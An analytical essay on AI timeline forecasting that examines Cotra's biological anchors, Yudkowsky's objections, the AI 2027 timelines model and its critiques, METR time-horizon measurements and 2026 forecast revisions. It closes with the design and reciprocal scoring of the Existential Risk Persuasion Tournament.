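w₁ × P(R₁ ≤ E(y)) + w₂ × P(R₂ ≤ E(y)) + …

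The "none of these" case adds no probability, because Cotra assumed it would mean no TAI this century. The resulting probability of TAI was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

The weighted mixture is a linear pool of mechanism arguments. If the anchors were separate measurements of the same quantity, Bayes' rule would require multiplying their distributions rather than averaging them. Suppose two estimates were bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with equal spreads and centres at 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP. Multiplying them would give a single bell curve centred on the geometric mean of the two centres, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, even if both originally gave that figure a low probability.

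 Cotra's anchors are rival accounts of the cheapest route to a TAI, so it makes sense to average their probabilities.

### An error that every anchor shares

All the anchors use the same forecasts of prices and spending. The forecasts of algorithmic progress differ a little between anchors but rest on the same evidence. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose effective computation starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and grows by a constant factor g each year without a ceiling. The wait for a requirement of R is then

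(log₁₀ R − 23) / log₁₀ g years.

The table applies this to each anchor's median.

| Anchor | g = 2.5 | g = 3.6 | g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's long-run rates multiply to about 2.5 a year, which puts the medium-horizon anchor close to her own median. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander gives 3.6 as the yearly growth that she and Davidson expected, and 10.7 as the actual figure. (Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which may explain why his figure is above 2.5.)

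Going from 3.6 to 10.7 divides every wait by 1.85. Someone who put all the weight on the lifetime anchor would have been wrong by the same factor as someone who put it all on the evolution anchor, so no choice of weights could have corrected the error. This is the extreme case of correlated errors, in which averaging removes none of the error. By contrast, if only the evolution anchor's requirement were a thousand times too high, correcting it would leave nine-tenths of the pool unchanged and hardly move the median.

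### Where the growth error came from

Alexander says Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

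Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which also reported the 44-fold improvement in image recognition that Davidson used. It covered six models and implied that the computation needed was halving every 16 months, a gain of 1.68 times a year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a TAI that nobody had built, and that a TAI might need progress on several problems at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

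The cautious adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it caused only about 30% of the error in algorithmic progress. The rest was already in the study. With the unadjusted figure, the medium-horizon anchor's date in the table would move from 2041 to 2037, still six years later than with the measured growth. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Cotra's reference class contained only one task, matching a 2012 image classifier. It was a poor match because the task was easy and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it.

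Davidson's 2023 compute-based model kept Cotra's framework and added the effect of AI on research. Davidson starts from the effective computation needed to train AI that could automate every task in the economy, and assumes that a system trained with about 10,000 times less could already automate 20% of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which brings full automation closer. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

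He also reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave a date of about 2030. The measured growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation needed far less computation than Davidson had assumed.

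People who like the method disagree about what went wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) thought that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had ignored how AI would help with AI research. Alexander's reply to this kind of explanation is that such help had barely begun to matter. The measured growth supports him, since most of the gap had opened by 2025.

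### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph, and he considered any date produced by combining it with guesses about the other two uninformative.

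Yudkowsky's historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Those supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's reasoning to arguing that because a brain runs on 20 watts, AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. The comparison of watts is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought the comparison of computation would seem just as silly if we knew how each used it.

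He argued that using several anchors did not help, because mixing the distributions from several wrong methods still produces nonsense. He added that the errors were predictably one-sided. An estimate of the compute needed by the most efficient known method tends to be too high, because people later find more efficient ones. When his imagined opponents replied that the model already included algorithmic progress, he called the halving time a tunable parameter and suggested that it explained how they arrived at the traditional forecast of thirty years.

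He is right that averaging can't create information, so if every anchor were unrelated to the truth, their mixture would be too. But the comparison with watts proves less than he wanted, because nobody has found that an AI's ability rises steadily with the power it draws, whereas it has risen fairly regularly with training computation. That is a good reason to measure progress in computation, though it doesn't show that the amount used by the brain or by evolution is the amount that the AI being forecast will need.

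The claim about one-sided errors has held up better. The computation needed for a given result fell faster than Cotra assumed, and Yudkowsky had singled out the parameter that turned out to be most wrong. However, he didn't propose another value for it, and his argument applies only when there is a known method whose computation can be estimated. Moravec had no such method, and the date he predicted was too early.

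One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post defended biological anchors as a bad way to forecast AI, but better than the alternatives. A second asked how far anyone should move on an argument that is weak but the best available. If people would produce weak arguments for 2050 whether or not AGI was coming then, seeing one is hardly evidence. For example, if the chance of seeing such an argument is 90% when the date is right and 80% when it is wrong, seeing it should multiply the odds of that date by only about 1.1. The first commenter replied that someone who starts with almost no opinion can reasonably move a long way on an argument with even a loose connection to reality. The two were partly using "crazy" to mean different things, and the first commenter rated the framework's chance of being broadly right as medium. I think the second commenter was right to compare those two probabilities, but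 nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate them.

### Who was vindicated

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except one or two parameters. Progress had come from more computation and had stayed smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander saw no sign of one. He did credit Yudkowsky's broader argument that AGI would come before 2050, either because current methods worked quickly or because people found better ones.

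A critic on the online forum LessWrong answered that the forecast was bad, that Yudkowsky's was much better, and that this should settle the matter. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's training-based model doesn't cover. The critic saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had been talking about, but granted that it didn't feel quite like a paradigm shift. Alexander considered it a kink in the trend, too small to count. Yudkowsky hadn't said beforehand how large a change would qualify, so the point is hard to decide.

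Nobody can score the dates yet, because AGI hasn't arrived. Both sides were comparing Cotra's median with newer forecasts, which Alexander puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some of those forecasts use her framework with updated inputs, so their agreement with a corrected version of her model only weakly confirms it. Yudkowsky's predictions are even harder to score because he gave few numbers. Alexander's 2022 essay mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that was not entirely serious.

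The inputs can be checked against measurements, and the results favour Alexander's account of what failed. Epoch AI measured algorithmic progress without using any AGI date, so the correction wasn't simply chosen to produce a popular answer. But correcting the growth rate doesn't test the anchors, which were Yudkowsky's main target.

Alexander argues that events have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. He seems to confuse the length of task that an AI can complete with Cotra's horizon, which concerns how quickly training can show whether a change helped. Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor 20% partly because skills learned from quick feedback might carry over to long tasks.

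### Anchors that cancel out

Alexander says the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium horizon alone gives almost the same answer. With growth of 3.6 times a year, the weighted average wait across the six anchors is indeed close to the wait for the medium horizon alone, at 20.8 years compared with 20.6.

The LessWrong critic was not reassured, and imagined an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. Even if the two cancelled out, you would doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic's real example was the evolution anchor, which is mostly computation by nematodes (tiny worms).

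The cancellation is not evidence that the middle is right. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the lifetime and evolution anchors is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, exactly the medium horizon's median, but the implausible values 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁹ FLOP have the same midpoint. The cancellation also depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. It applies only to the centre of the distribution, since dropping the outer anchors would make very early and very late dates less likely.

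However, one odd anchor doesn't discredit the others, which rest on different reasoning. The evolution anchor makes more sense as a rough upper limit than as an estimate, since an upper limit can be far too high and still be valid. Cotra thought there were fairly simple ways to improve on natural selection, but she left the anchor where it was, partly to make up for computation she might have missed. But by giving it 10% weight, she treated it as a serious candidate for the actual requirement, and the objection has some force against that choice.

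### Distributions instead of fixed growth rates

Cotra's distributions for the anchors' requirements spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she used single values for growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objected that her final distribution therefore left out much of the uncertainty. Its author also thought she was too optimistic about prices, which had recently been halving only every three and a half years. He expected a corrected forecast to be wider and later. A commenter pointed out that more uncertainty would also make early dates more likely.

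Uncertainty about growth can lengthen the average wait and also make an early date more likely. Suppose yearly growth has a 50% chance of being 3.6 times, and a 25% chance each of being 2 or 6.5 times, which are about equally far from 3.6 on a logarithmic scale. The medium-horizon anchor's date is then 2041, 2058 or 2034, respectively. The median is the same as if growth were certain to be 3.6 times, but the average wait rises from 20.6 to 23.4 years, and 2034 now has a 25% chance.

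Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who also thought that the fixed values made the model overconfident. Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions instead of fixed values, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term, which might have led her to spend more time on it.

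It probably wouldn't have produced the right number. The halving times in the evidence she cited ran from 13 to 36 months, while the measured rate corresponds to about seven and a half months. Even the fastest end of a distribution over that range would have put the medium-horizon anchor at 2036 instead of 2031.

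## The AI 2027 timelines model and its correction by judgement

Cotra based her forecast on comparisons with the brain because in 2020 nobody had a good measure of how close AI had come to doing people's work. By 2025 forecasters could extend a measured trend instead. The best-known attempt is the timelines model behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. (This is the Scott Alexander who assessed Cotra's report.) Its forecasters adjusted the model's dates by judgement, and often published the figures from before and after.

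### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

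According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people METR timed were as new to them as a freelance contractor would be. An eight-hour horizon is therefore much less than the ability to do a professional's daily job.

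When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the older set unreliable.

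The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### From a trend to a date

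The April 2025 model forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.

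They also had to choose the shape of the curve. In the exponential version every doubling takes equally long. In the "superexponential" version, to which they gave a weight of 40–45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The table applies both versions to the two thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

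| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

As n grows, the superexponential total approaches but never exceeds 45 months, so the curve passes every threshold by about the start of 2029. If AI in April 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would reach the ten-year threshold just eight months later than if it had started from 15 minutes. In this version, the date therefore depends largely on two assumed numbers (4.5 months and 10%) and much less on the measured horizon.

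The model then moved the dates earlier, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and added a few months for the superhuman coder to become fast and cheap. The first adjustment made even the "exponential" version grow faster than an exponential.

When the scenario came out, its authors' medians were already later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They still called 2027 the single most likely year, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

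### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal reviewed the model and its code. He objected most to the superexponential curve. He found the arguments for that particular curve weak, and the model treated both the starting horizon and the 10% figure as known exactly, although the 10% figure is one of its most important inputs.

He also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards in time, and it implied that progress in 2022 had been only about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024. Jurkovic's own estimate was much smaller, that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

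The forecasters preferred their second method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores, which gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulations used each forecaster's own range instead, August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these ranges. Titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood when he found that the write-up did list the forecasters' ranges in a table, but he still thought most readers would assume that the curve fed into the result. His complaint is fair, because readers need to know which numbers come from data before deciding how much to trust them.

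Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of this. The backwards run had exposed a bug, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own together moved the first method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid each critic $500.

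AI 2027 rejected the conclusion that its timelines model was bad. Titotal thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual or empirical support. AI 2027 answered that somebody deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of modelling, but checking the code and improving the method moved the median by 27 months. A forecaster who relies on a new model of this kind should therefore allow for an error of about two years, even before accounting for what the model leaves out.

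### When several curves fit the same data

Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the superexponential curve without the AI speed-up, and the other was a gentler curve that he made up. Both fitted the data closely, but the first predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed with this part of the critique.

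If two curves make the data equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The 40–45% weight on the superexponential curve was therefore an opinion about how AI develops, which the fit to past data did not confirm. METR showed that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this doesn't exclude every curve that bends upwards.

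More data will only slowly distinguish the exponential and superexponential curves. With the model's median inputs, the exponential version gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours after 18 months, and the superexponential version gives 7 hours. Measurements are too imprecise to detect that difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. After 30 months the two versions give 25 hours and 340 hours, a difference that would be easy to detect, but by then the superexponential version has passed Jurkovic's threshold.

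The shorter doubling time of 2026 could reflect either a superexponential curve or a single switch to a faster exponential, which would produce similar data so far but would not imply that doublings keep getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises another possibility, that some of the earlier growth may have been fast because models were passing through a range where longer tasks are hardly harder for an AI than shorter ones. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that this range runs from 2 to 30 minutes and that difficulty rises steadily outside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.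 He found no similar range among the longer tasks, where the superexponential argument needs one.

The main argument for that curve is theoretical. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and if a finite amount of computation is enough to build it, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. In April 2025 the AI 2027 team doubted this argument. METR scores absolute success, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so even a superhuman AI's horizon might stay finite. Titotal pointed out that the team was unwilling to endorse its only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. In their reply, they did endorse it and said they should have given the curve more weight, partly because long tasks all draw on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. Even if they are right, the forecast depends on when growth becomes faster than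 exponential, which the argument doesn't show.

### "All-things-considered" forecasts

The forecasters call their final numbers "all-things-considered" views. Each runs the model with their own inputs, lists what it leaves out, and adjusts the result by judgement. In April 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved it to 2030 to allow for errors he couldn't identify. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, he wrote that 2030 now looked more right. He then moved a new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, for the same reason and because a shortage of training data might slow progress.

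Kokotajlo instead moved his estimate most of the way to the model's later date, because he thought the model was probably right. His intuition had been that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away.

In August 2026 their co-author Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, and its figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. He thought the model was too confident. These are the numbers you get from Ord and colleagues' formula for a safety argument that may be unsound, if the model has a one in four chance of being badly wrong and the probabilities in that case are 30% and 50%:

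0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

Halstead didn't present his adjustment this way, and other combinations fit equally well, such as a one in two chance of error with fallback probabilities of 50% and 70%. But writing it out lets critics dispute how often models like this have failed and what a sensible person would believe without one.

Such corrections rest mostly on a belief that unknown problems cause delay. This is plausible for a project plan, since people leave steps out, but the record of AI timelines models is mixed. Bugs in the April 2025 model made its dates too early, whereas Cotra and Davidson underestimated growth, which made their dates too late. That record is a good reason to widen a distribution in both directions, but a much weaker reason to move all of it later, as Lifland and Halstead did.

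Lifland also had weak evidence that his first correction worked. No superhuman coder had arrived, so he was comparing the 2030 date with his own estimate eight months later.

A better check would use quantities that people can measure within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a forecast. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6's result, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her median, although the tasks had changed. Her adjustment seems to have been in the right direction, and in March she may have overreacted to one noisy measurement.

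One success proves little, but forecasters could build a record by publishing both the model's figure and the adjusted figure for next quarter's horizon, revenue or coding speed. They could then estimate how much weight the adjustments deserve, as Fildes and colleagues did with sales forecasts. That weight still might not apply to a milestone several years away.

### How the medians moved

The December 2025 model replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still extended METR's trend to a chosen threshold, but it also included limits on chips, labour and research. It predicted full coding automation 3–5 years later than the previous model had. The authors said their views had shifted more because of changes to the model than because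 of new evidence. They said the most important change was a lower estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (for Kokotajlo, "intelligence explosion") | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
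| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

New measurements explain part of the change in April 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR had no measurements that could show which threshold was right. With a constant doubling time of four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

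### Three ways to date full coding automation

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. This was one reason the August 2026 version added two other methods.

The first new method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

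The inputs again depended partly on judgement. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably missed the people who expected AI to help them most. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months to allow for one unusually strong model, and then to five months because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower.

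The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability, and each forecaster guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. The final forecast is a linear pool, or weighted mixture, of all three methods, with the most weight on uplift.

Each method is sensitive to a different guess:

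| Method | Change in one input | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Threshold of 3 years instead of 1 (doubling every 4 months) | 6 months later |
| Uplift | Threshold of 32 instead of 20 (doubling every 5 months) | 4 months later |
| Uplift | Current value of 1.2 instead of 2 | 12 months later |
| Revenue | Threshold ten times as high (growth of 6 times a year) | 15 months later |

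As claimed, the uplift method depends less on its threshold than the other methods do on theirs, but it depends heavily on a present-day number that people can't agree on.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods "independently" gave almost the same date, and he became slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply. The forecasters had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they admitted that they might have been biased towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs.

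Even with perfect discipline, the methods would share errors. All three use the same projection of how fast AI capability will grow, so a mistake in it would move all three dates together, just as a mistake about algorithmic progress moved all of Cotra's anchors. The same person also chose all three thresholds, and someone who expects automation soon will probably find lower ones natural.

Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard deviation of 1.2 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 1.9 years, hardly better than a single method. For a fairer test, three people who had not seen each other's work could each set the inputs for one method.

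### Measuring a scenario's pace

Kokotajlo used the scenario as a fourth source of evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its quantitative predictions with events and expressed each result as a pace. If a measure takes 16 months to make the progress the scenario predicted for 12, its pace is 75%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and later analysis raised this to 75%. The August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

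One advantage of this method is that anyone can check the predictions. But averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised February's figure from 58–66% to 75% or 84%. By August, the authors had also dropped some older predictions and revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. The calculation also assumes a constant pace.

Performance on real work may be much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and the original AI 2027 curve was over 100 times both. A constant gap of 33 times would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the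 delay longer.

The AI 2027 curve he used may not be a fair test of the model. Lifland had told titotal that the published graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model and had not come from the simulations.

### The update of November 2026

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and on 5 November it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

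Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues combined these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. On this measure, events were five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

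In the post, Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would do better with such a system alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

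One of their methods was to keep the August model and discard every simulation that didn't match the speed-up of 1.7. The median among the remaining runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding runs is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the model is sound, but the speed-up had a probability under 4% in the model, which is evidence that the model isn't sound. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model was badly wrong, and that the speed-up would have had a 30% probability in that case. Observing the speed-up raises the chance that the model is badly wrong to about 45%. They looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

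The estimate of 1.7 may itself be too high. Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he pointed out that METR had not ruled out faster growth in the computation Anthropic uses for experiments. Growth at twice the usual rate could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also doubted reports by Anthropic staff that AI made them many times more productive. An uplift of 7 would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers implied an uplift of about 1.3. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the estimate would fall to 1.45.

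The data also fit more than one interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and thought this matched quite well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the update but thought much of it should have happened months earlier.

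His complaint suggests a test that can be run before AGI arrives. If forecasts are well calibrated, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The group moved its medians to earlier dates in April, August and November 2026. Three revisions in the same direction can easily happen by chance, particularly when they respond to related evidence, but a longer run would suggest that the forecasters were revising too little each time.

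The November forecast also undermines Lifland's verdict on his first correction. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the uncorrected date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder will have been closer than the corrected date of 2030, and the buggy model's date of August 2027 may be even closer.

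## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who forecast AI timelines can compare at least some of their numbers with new measurements every few months, but nobody can do that for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the survey on AI and biological risk, asked 169 people to estimate that probability and then argue about it for four months. Roughly half were superforecasters, whose records came mostly from short-run questions about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. There is mixed evidence for reading the result as a contest between base rates and mechanism arguments.

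### Four stages

Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who did the same for AI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's count must be the right one, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run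 questions, and explain their answers. In total they wrote more than five million words. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts, people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on the questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030.

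### Scoring forecasts for 2100

A small bonus payable in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. It rewarded them for how accurately they predicted those groups' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why predicting other people might encourage honest work. Suppose a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others' average. If squared errors measure both, her best forecast is

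(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

If a forecaster thinks everyone's information is unbiased, she expects the others to give the same estimate as hers, and she reports what she believes. But if she believes 3%, expects the others to say 0.4% and weights the two equally, she reports 1.7%. The tournament avoided this problem by asking forecasters separately for their own beliefs and their predictions of what others would say. However, the institute mainly reports the median beliefs, and forecasters weren't rewarded for the accuracy of their beliefs about 2100.

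Forecasters might also settle on an answer that takes little work. Suppose three of them win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true if they all say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Karger and colleagues show that only the last outcome remains stable if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everybody expects hard work to lead to the same number. For AI risk, the second assumption looks doubtful, since the two groups still disagreed widely after months of work.

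Karger and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be scored on accuracy, on how well they predicted a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or not at all. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with accuracy scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, accuracy scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on questions about next month, but much weaker evidence about 2100, because the panel may be wrong in ways that no one can detect.

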